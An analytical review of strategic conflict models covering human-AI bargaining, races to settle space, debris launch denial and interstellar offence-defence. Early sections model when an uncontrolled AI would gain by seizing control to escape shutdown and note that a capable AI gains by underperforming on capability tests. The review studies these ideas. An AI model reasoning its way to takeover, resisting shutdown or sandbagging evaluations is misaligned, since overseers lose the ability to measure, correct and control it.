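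In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that requires less trust. The United States would concentrate on being able to withstand whatever its rivals develop, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. If this worked, each side would lose less by coming second and so would have less reason to attack or to cut precautions.

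### People and AI as the two sides

If a race produces AI that nobody controls, the AI becomes a party to the bargaining. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs about as powerful as humanity, because much stronger AIs would lose almost nothing by fighting people and the bargaining model would no longer apply.

Goldstein expects the balance of power to keep moving towards the AIs. Developers can make AI more capable by adding data and computing power, some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. The abrupt changes worry him most because they leave little time for concessions.

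Some of the bargains would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch makes an AI weaker, and letting it improve itself makes it stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even a limited right to self-improvement causes a limited shift. Limited shifts may be manageable, though, if people gain protection at the same pace.

Goldstein also fears that a war would be hard to contain. In his example, each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, they get 0.4 each, and if both choose total war, they get 0.1 each. A side that chooses total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets 0. Restraint is the better choice only if each side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by stopping at a coastline or sparing cities, limits that both sides could recognise without discussion. AIs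 might have no cities or civilians, so the same limits would protect only humans. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI, measuring its abilities better and perhaps giving AIs territory or a role in democratic politics.

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates when an AI would gain by seizing control. The AI gets a reward of 1 in each period, and people shut it down with probability p per period. It can end that risk by confronting people and seizing control, which carries a one-time penalty of C. With a discount factor of 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50 and confrontation is worth 99 − C, so the AI confronts people if C is below about 49. Saklakov argues that when an AI loses nothing by confrontation, people will foresee this and try to shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible.

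He assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would need at least a 51% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, even at C = 0. He also treats the risk of shutdown, p, as fixed, though people could offer to reduce it. At C = 10, the AI would cooperate if p were below about 0.12%. But the AI would have to believe that people would keep p that low, and people would have to believe that the AI wouldn't use the time to get stronger.

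*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* compares peace with what people had before AI, which is a higher standard than being better off than in a war. People get a share x of all resources and the AI gets the rest. Without human help, the AI keeps a fraction θ of its productivity. People need a share x_h to live as well as before, and the AI needs to leave them at least x̄ to keep their labour and institutions going. If the AI cares nothing for people, some division leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other only when

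θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Suppose AI makes people ten times as productive with what they have, so that x_h is 0.1, and x̄ is no higher. A good deal is then possible until the AI can do 90% as well without people. After that, people can stay above their old standard only if they can do enough damage in a conflict or the AI cares about them. An AI that needs no help would leave them a tenth of the resources only if they could destroy more than a tenth of its potential output.

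The paper also gives the minimum weight, between 0 and 1, that such an independent AI must place on human welfare. The minimum is 0.61 if the AI's output per unit of resources is 10, and 0.99 if its output is 1,000, though the exact figures depend on the units chosen for each side's payoff. This increase assumes that the AI's use for resources grows much faster than people's needs shrink. If people's needs (x_h) fell a hundredfold while the AI's output rose a hundredfold, the minimum would stay at 0.61.

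Aydin Mohseni's argument depends most on the assumption that AI needs people less as it becomes more capable, which he defends but doesn't derive. New kinds of human work might keep appearing, in which case AI could continue to depend on people. He also accepts that an AI that can get all it wants elsewhere might leave people with what they have, though an AI with unlimited wants would take Earth's resources too.

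Even without a war, people could end up worse off than before AI existed, by accepting a peaceful deal that is better for them than fighting. Conflict can arise because they foresee this. In a two-period version, people can halt the development of more independent AI while they still have the power to, and they do so if they expect a worse deal later. Sometimes both sides would have been better off with a later division than with halting, but the commitment problem arises again because a promise of that division would have to bind an agent that may later be cleverer than whoever enforces it.

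Mohseni adds that people may not know when to halt. If they would stop any AI that proved highly capable, a capable AI gains by doing badly on tests, whether or not it cares about people. He therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, and recommends agreeing on binding terms while people can still stop the transition.

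## First-mover advantage in settling space

If nobody gains a decisive advantage on Earth, the rivals may reach space before agreeing how to divide it. Nobody owns the other stars, or the sunlight that misses the planets, so each side may expect to keep whatever it reaches first. Economists study races like this with contest models, in which a competitor's chance of winning depends on how much it spends compared with its rivals.

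### What the rivals would waste

Suppose A spends a share a of the prize, B spends a share b, and A wins everything with probability a/(a + b). A's expected payoff is then

a/(a + b) − a.

Suppose rivals A and B spend a and b, measured as fractions of the prize's value. A little more spending raises A's chance of winning at the rate b/(a + b)², so A should keep spending as long as that rate is above 1. Two equal rivals stop when each has spent a quarter of the prize's value, as the rivals in Skaperdas's model do with arms, so together they spend half of what the prize is worth.

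The more rivals there are, the more of the prize they waste. With n equal rivals, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize, so together they spend (n − 1)/n of it. Three rivals therefore waste two thirds of the prize, and ten waste 90%. Each of the ten can expect a hundredth of the prize after subtracting what it spends, compared with a tenth if they had shared it.

The waste also grows when a small lead in spending has a large effect on who wins. If A spends a, B spends b, and A wins with probability aᵐ/(aᵐ + bᵐ), two equal rivals each spend m/4 of the prize's value. Together they spend a quarter of its value at m = 1/2 and all of it at m = 2.

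These results assume that the rivals can spend resources equal to a large part of the prize, which nobody today can do. Suppose each side owns one planetary system and the prize is 2 × 10²¹ stars. Both sides would spend everything they had, because spending a little more would always be worth far more than the resources it used. But their combined spending would equal only about one part in 10²¹ of the prize.

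If both sides are careful, each can expect 0.5 of the prize. If only one skips the safeguard, it can expect 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and its careful rival only 0.27. If both skip it, each can expect about 0.41, which is still more than the 0.27 a side would get by being careful alone. So both skip it, and 19% of the prize is lost on average, even though neither side has spent much.

A race could also leave no time for reflection. A group that had not yet decided what it wanted from the galaxies might launch anyway, and its probes would carry whatever aims it had at the time. Sandberg (2018) warns in *Space races* that groups lose the ability to enforce coordination over such distances. If they set bad rules before losing contact, or none at all, the waste could be enormous.

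### Burning resources at the frontier

Rivals might also waste resources long after the first launch. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of settlement that spreads from star to star. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star system, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. Hanson thinks prior claims would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

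He assumes that colonies differ in what they want, that they can act on it, and that the wave has been spreading for a long time. If colonies at the front could still grow in number, some could launch sooner or fly faster and pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until the front moves as fast as it can without dying out. At that speed, on average only one of each colony's seeds survives to found another colony, even if the colony launches a million.

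Colonies at the front would also put great effort into making their seeds sturdier. If the danger is the same in every light year and only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the journey, a seed that faces half the danger has a one-in-a-million chance, so a million of these would produce as many survivors on average as a trillion ordinary ones.

Most settled stars would eventually be far behind the front. But if the colonists there kept their ancestors' priorities, they would try to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A slower wave of colonists with other priorities could use what was left. If it moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would have covered less than half the volume the first wave had.

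Hanson's model doesn't imply that the colonists should leave early. While resources at home are growing quickly, waiting lets a colony launch more and better seeds. Even a group that cared only about leading the wave might therefore stay in the solar system until its growth slowed. (The model assumes that technology has stopped improving.)

Sandberg doubts that rapid settlement would waste so much. Hanson's result depends on many generations of colonies competing with their neighbours. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg, a civilisation uses a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and the probes then repeat the process to reach the stars in each galaxy. This takes few generations, so selection has much less opportunity to favour the most reckless colonists.

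Launching fast probes also takes a surprisingly small part of the resources a civilisation could reach. Sandberg compares probes whose total energy is twice the energy in their mass, which travel at 87% of the speed of light, with probes for which the ratio is 100 million. To launch the faster probes, a civilisation would have to gather resources from a region only 464 times as wide. He thinks groups might still use vast amounts if the journey is so dangerous that most probes fail, or if two groups are already travelling as fast as probes can survive and each launches extra probes to improve its chances.

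Using resources too early could waste more than using them for travel. Sandberg cites an estimate he made with Armstrong and Milan Ćirković that early use can reduce what resources achieve by a factor of 10³⁰, because computers could do far more with the same energy in a much colder universe.

If Sandberg is right, a group that wants something besides expansion could keep up with one that wants only to expand by putting its early resources into speed and pursuing its other aims after settling. Someone who wants vast numbers of happy people in the far future can wait, though people alive today can't. The cosmic preservationists that Baum and Owe describe would have to reach a galaxy before anyone else and then leave it alone.

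Some colonies might never stop racing to settle space, and they would outrun those that did. Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Animals may cooperate within a tribe, but tribes and species compete with little coordination. Groups might avoid such a race if they agreed on ownership before anyone left and found a way to enforce it far from home.

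### When the prize is also a source of power

An agreement on ownership is hard to keep when a larger share also brings more power. A side can use solar collectors, metals and factories to build weapons, or to reach the next resources first. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models this problem for two states, A and B, bargaining over territory. In each round, A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or starts a war that eliminates one of them. A's chance of winning depends on the share it held in the previous round.

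If power changes smoothly with holdings, the sides never fight, but how much one of them loses through small concessions depends on how strongly resources affect power. Let A's share be x and its chance of winning be

½ + r(x − ½),

as long as this stays between 0 and 1. The number r measures how strongly extra resources affect the odds. The table assumes that each side would lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting, that both discount each round by 5%, and that they start with half each.

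| Effect of resources on power (r) | What happens | Does the starting division matter? |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | A's share rises towards 0.7 and settles there | Hardly |
| 1 | A gains 0.005 per round and has everything after 100 rounds | Only to how long it takes |
| 2 | A gains more each round and has everything after about 50 | Yes. If A starts below 0.4, it loses almost everything |

A has an advantage here because it makes all the offers, but the broader pattern doesn't depend on that. Fearon finds that when extra resources add less and less power, most starting divisions lead to a rough balance. When extra resources add more and more power, a sufficiently unequal start ends with the weaker side eliminated or nearly eliminated.

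Interstellar races may be closer to the second pattern. In Sandberg's model, a group makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to power them, converting mass into energy perfectly. The probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. If A uses 40% of its resources for probes, they travel at about 0.92 of light speed. A rival with half of A's resources would have to use 80% of its own to build the same number, so its probes would travel at only 0.6 of light speed. They would reach a star 1,000 light years away nearly 600 years after A's.

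If the rival had 99% of A's resources, it would arrive only two years late but still come second everywhere. Sandberg concludes that when each group can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources completely pre-empts the other.

In settling space, a side with slightly more than half the resources might get almost everything, and a small transfer near the halfway point could reverse the odds. Such a jump in a side's odds can cause war, as can the jump from gaining a mountain pass. Fearon finds that war can also happen when resources come in lumps that the sides can't divide. In that case, if both sides are patient, they stay at peace when they are roughly equal or extremely unequal, but fight when the imbalance is moderate. Powell sees the same basic mechanism in these conflicts, preventive wars, and pre-emptive attacks by a side that gains from striking first.

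The jump may be less sharp than Sandberg's simplest case suggests. The smaller group could send fewer and faster probes to a few good targets. Its rival could do the same if it found out in time, so the smaller group would depend on surprise. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can safely travel. Once both groups reached that limit, extra resources would no longer make their probes faster, and the smaller group might win some races because its rival's probes failed on the way.

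### How an early lead grows

As with Coefficient Giving's cyclists, a fixed head start matters more the faster both sides grow. If both double their resources every T years, a lead of L years gives the leader

2^(L/T)

times as much as its rival. They can't go on doubling for ever, and the ratio may become permanent when they run out of room. The table shows how they would divide the Sun's light if one started a year early and both kept growing at the same rate until they were using all of it.

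| Doubling time | Leader's resources compared with its rival's | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 53% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

A better design can still make up for a late start. Suppose the leader doubles every six months, and a rival that starts a year later doubles every five. The rival catches up six years after the leader began, when the leader has grown about 4,000-fold. If there isn't room for that much growth, the leader finishes ahead.

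Most of the energy in the solar system comes from the Sun. A group could collect it with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Even a swarm that caught only a thousandth of the Sun's light would collect about two million times as much as reaches Earth.

A single party might control the long-term future by dominating Earth, controlling the Sun's energy, or reaching most other stars first. For a group that hasn't yet won on Earth, the Sun seems a better target than another star. A ship using today's kinds of rocket would take a very long time to reach the nearest stars. If a laser pushed the ship instead, a rival that controlled the Sun's energy might block the beam, leaving the ship too slow or unable to stop when it arrived. The rival could then use the Sun's energy to launch faster ships of its own.

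A swarm could grow quickly because each collector provides energy to mine material and build more collectors. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to take Mercury apart, the mining lasts 31 years, but 99% of the material comes in the last four. Informal estimates, based partly on unpublished modelling, suggest a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build. In these estimates, the collecting area grows about 80-fold in the first four years after collectors start powering the construction of more collectors, and about 150-fold in the first five.

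On those numbers, if the first mover began with $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would need about $40 billion to catch up. That 80-fold increase is a doubling roughly every seven and a half months. The pace could be much faster if machines could build a collector in days or weeks, or much slower if some essential material were scarce.

The first mover might also hide what it was doing. It could claim that its collectors were there to power an asteroid mine. Collectors a few millimetres thick would be very hard to see edge-on from Earth, and asteroids on the far side of the Sun would be out of view. But much of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Developing it quickly might take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, and an effort that size would be hard to keep secret. Rivals could also place telescopes elsewhere in the solar system, so concealment seems possible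 for a while but unlikely to last.

Two swarms might not be able to share the Sun peacefully even if neither side attacked the other, because collectors in closer orbits would shade those farther out. A collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun needs only about 15% of the area of one at Earth's distance to catch the same light. A latecomer with more heat-resistant materials could therefore take light from a much larger swarm. Each side would have a reason to move inward until its collectors could no longer get rid of the heat. So the side with the better design might win even if it started late. An agreement to divide the sunlight would need rules about orbits as well as the number of collectors.

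A more basic objection is that no serious rival would wait a year to start. Anyone who could build self-copying factories in space could probably build them on Earth too. Everyone with the technology would then be trying to grow as fast as possible, and waiting a year would be like a country today choosing not to grow for a century. The leads in the table would therefore be much shorter. A weaker group could still pull ahead if it put far more of its resources into space, especially if it already owned mines and factories there, while the others competed on Earth.

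Growth on Earth could also decide the contest before space settlement does, as in Davidson's illustration of a country outgrowing the world. The sunlight reaching Earth carries several thousand times as much energy as people use, so there might be room on Earth for the leader's 200-fold growth. Space would then matter mainly as something the winner took afterwards. It matters more to the contest itself if several powers are still roughly equal on Earth when large-scale construction around the Sun begins.

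### Blocking others from leaving

The first group to settle beyond Earth might try to extend its lead by stopping others from following. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a self-described rough research note, examines whether a group could do this by filling low orbits with debris.

The note estimates that debris would currently destroy only about one in two million rockets on their way out. The risk is this low because a rocket crosses the most dangerous region in about eight minutes, whereas a satellite stays in low orbit for years. Even a runaway series of accidental collisions, in which debris from each one causes more, probably wouldn't trap anyone on Earth. On very pessimistic assumptions, each launch would suffer an average of 0.25 fatal collisions. About 78% of rockets would still get through, so a group would need to launch about 28% more to get the same number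 out.

Deliberate blocking is more worrying. A rocket that can expect E fatal collisions has an e^(−E) chance of getting through. At ten expected collisions, a group would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that at least one rocket escaped. Forethought says that 6,000 tons of fragments about a millimetre wide could create this level of risk, assuming any fragment would destroy a rocket it hit. But its formula gives about 59,000 tonnes, and the difference seems to come from a mistake in converting kilograms to tons.

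That is nearly 30 times the total payload mass launched worldwide in 2024. At $1,000 per kilogram, putting it into orbit would cost about $59 billion. If launch prices fell to 2% of today's level over the next 15 years, as Forethought's projection suggests, the cost would be about $1.2 billion. However, Forethought expects the real requirement to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger than its worst case, since many fragments would be the wrong size or wouldn't destroy the rocket.

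Shielding would make blocking harder still. At these speeds, a fragment that hits a thin outer layer breaks into smaller pieces, which a second wall can stop. Forethought estimates that the second wall would need 0.66 centimetres of aluminium, compared with 4.6 for a single solid wall. On a rocket the size of SpaceX's Falcon 9, that is about 10 tons instead of 75, and the walls of the fuel tanks already provide some of it. The advantage of using two walls could disappear if someone designed fragments that didn't break up.

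Protecting rockets also scales better than launching more of them. If each rocket faced a hundred expected collisions, an unprotected group would need more launches than there are grains of sand on Earth to get one through. Shields that stopped 99% of the dangerous fragments would cut this to one expected collision per rocket, and more than a third of the rockets would get through. Forethought therefore thinks rockets more likely than not have the advantage over debris.

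A group on Earth would also struggle to put so much debris in place. Other countries would see the launches and could bomb the launch sites. They could also launch their own craft before the debris blocked the way, and those craft would only have to delay the first mover. The smallest particles fall back within days or months, so the group would have to keep replacing them. A group powerful enough to prevent all interference could probably have dominated Earth directly.

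A base on the Moon would be harder to attack. Leaving the Moon takes about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, compared with around 32 to reach low orbit from Earth. But loose rock thrown from the Moon would swing past Earth or fall into the atmosphere without settling into a low orbit, so the base would need steerable vehicles to carry the debris and slow it down. Slowing down by repeatedly skimming the atmosphere might take three to six months, which would give everyone else time to react.

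Even a temporary blockade could matter. If the first mover's resources doubled every seven and a half months and its rivals could not grow in the meantime, a one-year blockade would roughly triple its advantage, and a four-year blockade would multiply it by about 80. Forethought did not study sabotage of launch sites or attacks on rockets during takeoff, which it says could be far more effective than debris.

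### What a year's delay would cost

A group with no rivals would lose very little by waiting. A year's delay would put around 360 billion stars, roughly a large galaxy's worth, permanently out of reach, but that is only about two parts in ten billion of what Ord calls the affectable universe. Even a million-year delay would put only about 0.02% out of reach.

A group that waits could lose far more to a rival than to the expansion of the universe. If two equal groups would otherwise divide the prize, a group that waited a year and lost everything would give up half the prize, about 2.5 billion times what it would have lost to expansion in that year. A group can therefore believe that reflection is worth a very long wait and still be afraid to wait a month unless its rival waits too.

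Launching first doesn't guarantee arriving first, however. Suppose one probe travels at speed v₁ to a target at distance D, and a rival launches a faster probe at speed v₂ after a delay d. Sandberg points out that the later probe arrives first if

D(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

A probe travelling at 60% of light speed can leave up to 1.3 years after one travelling at 50% and still reach a star four light years away first. If two probes travel at nearly light speed to a galaxy a billion light years away, the later one can make up a year's delay by going faster by about a billionth of light speed. So while probes are still improving, a group that wants distant galaxies should often wait for better probes. Once technology stops improving, the larger group wins in Sandberg's simple model of the race, so the smaller one has a reason to launch early and in secret.

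Gathering nearby resources first can also be better than leaving immediately for a distant target. In one of Sandberg's examples, group 1 spends most of a solar system's resources to reach a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. Group 2 would take 361 years if it left immediately, but it could arrive in 214 years in total if it first gathered resources from nearby stars. To beat group 1, it has to gather for at least seven years but no more than about 40. Group 1 could have prevented this by sending its faster probes to the nearby stars first.

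Competition with aliens would increase the losses from delay, but perhaps not by much. Suppose two civilisations start a billion light years apart and expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light. If one starts a year late, the border between them moves half a light year towards it. Even if it lost a layer that thick from the whole surface of a region 500 million light years in radius, it would lose only about three parts in a billion of its volume. But two groups that both start from Earth would be racing for the same places in every direction, and the slightly faster one might reach all of them first.

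An agreement between those groups to delay settlement could save nearly all of the prize, but each would want to know what would happen if the other cheated. If A secretly sent probes to distant galaxies and B noticed a year later, B could probably still overtake them, provided it had similar resources and could build slightly faster probes. Cheating close to home is more dangerous because if A spent four years secretly expanding its solar collectors, it might have 80 times the collecting area that B could begin with, and could use that advantage in every later race.

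Rivals who wanted time to think might therefore need to agree first on how to divide the asteroids and the Sun's energy, and could leave the division of distant galaxies until later. They couldn't leave it indefinitely, because once both sides can launch probes at the highest speed that probes can survive, a side that launches a year later can't catch up.

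## Attack and defence between planets, stars and galaxies

Arriving first at a star is worth much less if a rival can take it later. A settlement's safety depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is the amount of resources an attacker needs to overcome each unit of resources a defender uses. Safety also depends on how much either side gains by striking first.

### When striking first pays

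Fearon illustrates the danger with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to keep the peace. Even if they expect to keep meeting for years, the threat of later retaliation doesn't deter an attack, because the victim would be dead.

Suppose A wins a war with probability p_f if A strikes first and p_s if B does. Attacking is worth p_f − c_A to A, so A won't settle for a smaller share. B wins with probability 1 − p_s when it strikes first, so attacking is worth 1 − p_s − c_B to B, and B will leave A at most p_s + c_B. No division satisfies both sides if

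p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

If A's chance of winning is p_f = 0.7 when it strikes first and p_s = 0.4 when B does, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, then A demands at least 0.6 and B will let A have at most 0.5. If they split 0.55 to 0.45, each can gain 0.05 by attacking first. But if each is equally likely to strike first, war is worth only 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B. Both would do better by keeping to the split, but neither can trust the other to do so.

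Whether a division is stable depends on the losses each side would suffer in a war it started. If surprise cut the attacker's losses to 0.02, a first-strike advantage of 0.05 would rule out a stable division, however badly the victim suffered.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that such wars are rare because first-strike advantages seldom outweigh the costs of war. Smaller advantages still narrow the bargaining range. In the example, an advantage of 0.15 would shrink it from 0.2 to 0.05, and a slight disagreement about the odds could then eliminate it. The rarity of such wars between countries is also little reassurance if the prize is every reachable star, because even a tiny first-strike advantage could then tempt rivals with linear values to attack, as could a tiny shift in power.

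### How fear can start a war nobody wants

War can also break out between two sides that would each leave a peaceful neighbour alone, because each fears an immediate attack by the other. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. It differs from a preventive war, in which a side attacks because it fears its rival's future strength.

Suppose two equal rivals hold half the prize each. A side that strikes first wins with probability 0.6, a simultaneous attack gives even odds, and war costs each side 0.15. Attacking a peaceful rival is worth 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 each already has. But if the rival is about to attack, attacking too is worth 0.35 and waiting is worth only 0.25. A side that would lose c by fighting therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above

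1 − 0.1/c,

which is one third when c is 0.15.

Now suppose that neither side knows the other's c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 0.2. There is also a 5% chance that a side is fanatical and will attack whatever happens. That chance is enough to make the sides with the lowest c attack, which raises the overall chance of attack to 10%. Sides with a slightly higher c then attack for fear of being attacked, and the chance climbs to 16%, 23%, 33% and 51%, after which everyone attacks. Sides that wanted peace end up with between 0.3 and 0.4 instead of 0.5. If c ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, the same process would stop at about 8%, because most sides would have too much to lose.

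Baliga and Sjöström note that costly signals, or sometimes just talking, can reduce the danger, but the sides generally need a binding treaty to escape it. They give the First World War as a commonly cited example. On one account, governments hurried to mobilise in 1914 because each feared that its enemy would strike first and decisively. The historian Fritz Fischer argued instead that Germany wanted to expand. Historians still disagree about this even with the archives open, so a government in the middle of a crisis can hardly be sure of its rival's motives.

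### The dark forest

The "dark forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, applies the same fear to civilisations around different stars. A civilisation can't tell whether a stranger is peaceful, and asking would reveal its position. A stranger that is harmless today may also become dangerous before another message can reach it. A civilisation's safest policy is supposedly to stay silent and destroy any others it detects.

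This fits the pre-emptive condition if one shot is certain to destroy a civilisation that hasn't noticed its attacker. Then p_f is 1 and p_s is 0, so a division is stable only if the two sides' combined losses from war would equal the whole prize.

But p_f falls quickly once the target has spread out. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of a thousand settlements, independently of the rest, its chance of destroying them all is about one in 23,000. Any survivors could retaliate. The attacker also has to rely on old information. If the target is 500 light years away, the attacker sees it as it was 500 years ago, and a weapon takes at least another 500 years to arrive. A civilisation that appeared to occupy a single planet might have colonies around several stars by then.

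Shooting first is also dangerous, because other civilisations might see the shot and, by the same reasoning, destroy whoever fired it. If a civilisation thinks a stranger is 1% likely to attack it, but that shooting first is 2% likely to reveal its position to someone who will, it is safer not to shoot.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, takes Earth's survival as good evidence that no mature civilisation intent on destroying its competitors lives nearby. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only those whose planet has survived can observe that it has. Still, the dark forest argument seems to apply mainly when civilisations are close neighbours and at least one still lives on a single planet, and only if an attacker can strike without revealing itself.

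### Could one galaxy conquer another?

Wiblin contrasts the dark forest with a more peaceful picture from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that defenders would have the advantage in a war between mature civilisations in different galaxies. Millidge imagines one civilisation in the Milky Way and another in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. Each can use the energy of all its galaxy's stars, neither has anything useful left to invent, and nothing travels faster than light. The attacker can use beams of light, very fast projectiles or an invasion fleet.

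**Beams.** A beam gives no warning, because no signal can arrive before it. Suppose the attacker could direct 10³⁵ watts at Earth. Blowing the planet apart takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in about two milliseconds if all of it hit. (Wiblin's figure of a few microseconds is roughly a thousand times too short.)

Most of the light would miss, however, because a beam spreads as it travels. The radius of the spot it makes is about

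1.22 λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the emitter. Light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre, sent from an emitter 1,000 kilometres wide, would spread over a circle about 30 million kilometres in radius by the time it crossed between the galaxies. Earth would catch one part in 20 million of it, and would need about 13 hours to receive enough energy to blow it apart. To keep the beam within 300 kilometres of its centre, the attacker would need an array nearly 100 million kilometres wide. Separate emitters orbiting a star could form one, but the attacker would have to coordinate them to within a fraction of a wavelength.

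The conclusion in *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) that beams are ineffective between galaxies rests on an arithmetic mistake. For an emitter one kilometre wide, the paper gives a spot about three light years across, but its own formula gives about 200 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. That is roughly a thousand times smaller, so the light would be about a million times as intense as the paper states. For a planet-sized emitter, the paper gives a spot 20 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, but the formula gives a fiftieth of the distance from Earth to the Sun. A galaxy-wide civilisation could presumably build larger emitters, which would make beams a serious threat to planets and anything else on a predictable path.

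Moving targets are much safer. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a free-floating habitat changed its speed by just one metre per second at the start of those five million years, it could be 160 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected it. The attacker would need about 30 million of those wide spots to cover everywhere the habitat might be. A change of 100 metres per second would raise the number to 300 billion. Millidge's defenders therefore take hydrogen out of their stars and spread it among billions of moving habitats, each with its own fuel. This is less efficient than collecting starlight in fixed places, and the defenders lose that efficiency even if nobody attacks.

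**Projectiles.** An object moving at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy per kilogram as 28 million tonnes of TNT, and it can steer towards a habitat that has moved. But the light from its launch arrives first. A target at a distance of D light years gets at most

D(1/v − 1)

years of warning, where v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of light speed. Between the two galaxies this is about 280,000 years at v = 0.9, slightly more than the 250,000 that Wiblin gives. At v = 0.99 it falls to 25,000.

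The defender may miss the launch and notice the projectile only later, which leaves much less warning. Suppose a telescope beside the target first detects light that left the projectile when it was one light hour away, moving at 90% of light speed. By the time that light arrives, the projectile has covered most of the distance and will hit in under seven minutes. If the defender fires a laser immediately, the light meets the projectile about three and a half minutes before impact.

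Even that might be enough, because the defender only has to make the projectile miss. Moving it 100 kilometres off course in the remaining time would require a sideways speed of about 475 metres per second. Even if the defender used only the pressure of laser light from one side, this would take less than a 300,000th of the projectile's kinetic energy. Boiling material off the projectile's surface would push it harder for the same energy. Even if only a thousandth of the laser light hit the projectile, the defender would use far less energy than the attacker.

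The attacker could respond by splitting each projectile into many pieces that dodge, or by destroying the telescopes first. The defender's advantage therefore depends on having enough lasers, and enough sensors far from the target, before the attack begins. These preparations might alarm a rival, because large lasers can be used to attack as well as defend.

**Invasion fleets.** A fleet sent to take over a galaxy has to slow down on arrival. To stop from 90% of light speed, a perfect rocket that expelled only light would need to start braking with 4.4 times the mass it delivered. If the exhaust moved at a tenth of light speed, the ratio would be 2.5 million. A slower fleet needs less fuel, but at a tenth of light speed it would give the defender up to 22.5 million years of warning. Ships could also brake by dragging magnetic fields through thin gas, which saves fuel but would probably make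 them easy to see. The fleet would then face a civilisation that already controlled the local resources.

*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* considers self-copying probes the strongest weapon, because they take material and energy from the galaxy they attack. If each probe makes ten copies every 5,000 years, a million probes become 10¹⁷ in 55,000 years. That growth is more plausible in an empty galaxy than in one whose owners already use all the material and energy and watch for intruders. But the defenders couldn't expect to stop every probe. If each of a million probes had a one-in-a-million chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The defenders would therefore also have to find and destroy new colonies before they grew.

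The probes might also fail on their own through copying errors. If each copy has a 99.9% chance of being perfect, only 37% of probes will match the original design after a thousand generations. Probes that lost the instructions to attack could spend all their resources on copying themselves and outnumber the rest. An attacker might therefore fill a galaxy with machines that serve no one's aims.

Millidge's main conclusion still holds with the corrected figures, at least for a defender that has already spread out. His conclusion that fixed targets are vulnerable also holds, although the beams would be harder to focus than he suggests. But the assumption that the two sides are equally strong is important, because a group that controlled a hundred galaxies might overwhelm a prepared defender in one, even if defence took far fewer resources than attack.

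### How the balance changes with distance

The advantage Millidge describes depends partly on distance. The table shows how old an attacker's information is when its beam arrives, how far a target drifts in that time after changing its speed by one metre per second, and the longest warning the target could have of a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed.

| Separation | Age of information | Drift | Longest warning |
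|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and Mars, 225 million km | 25 minutes | 1.5 km | 1.4 minutes |
| Neighbouring stars, 4 light years | 8 years | 250,000 km | 5 months |
| Distant stars, 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 63 million km | 110 years |
| Milky Way and Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 280,000 years |

For an emitter of a given size, doubling the distance between two stars doubles both the target's drift and the radius of the beam when it arrives. The attacker still needs the same number of beam spots to cover the target's possible positions, but each spot has four times the area and so needs four times the energy to be as deadly. A more distant target also has more time to change course again.

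Distance also helps prevent accidental wars. Baliga and Sjöström point out that when a quick response is crucial, a faulty warning system can make a country launch its missiles by mistake. Rivals in different galaxies would usually have plenty of time to check a suspected launch, while those with bases around the same planet might have only seconds.

In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg argues that war looks unlikely at some distances but not at others. Earth orbit is dangerous because everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are all serious threats. There is also little cover.

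Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit decisively towards defence. Destroying one satellite removes a quarter of a four-satellite network, but only 0.02% of a network of 5,000. Large numbers protect a network well against an attacker that has to hit satellites one by one, but less well against debris or a software attack that could disable many at once.

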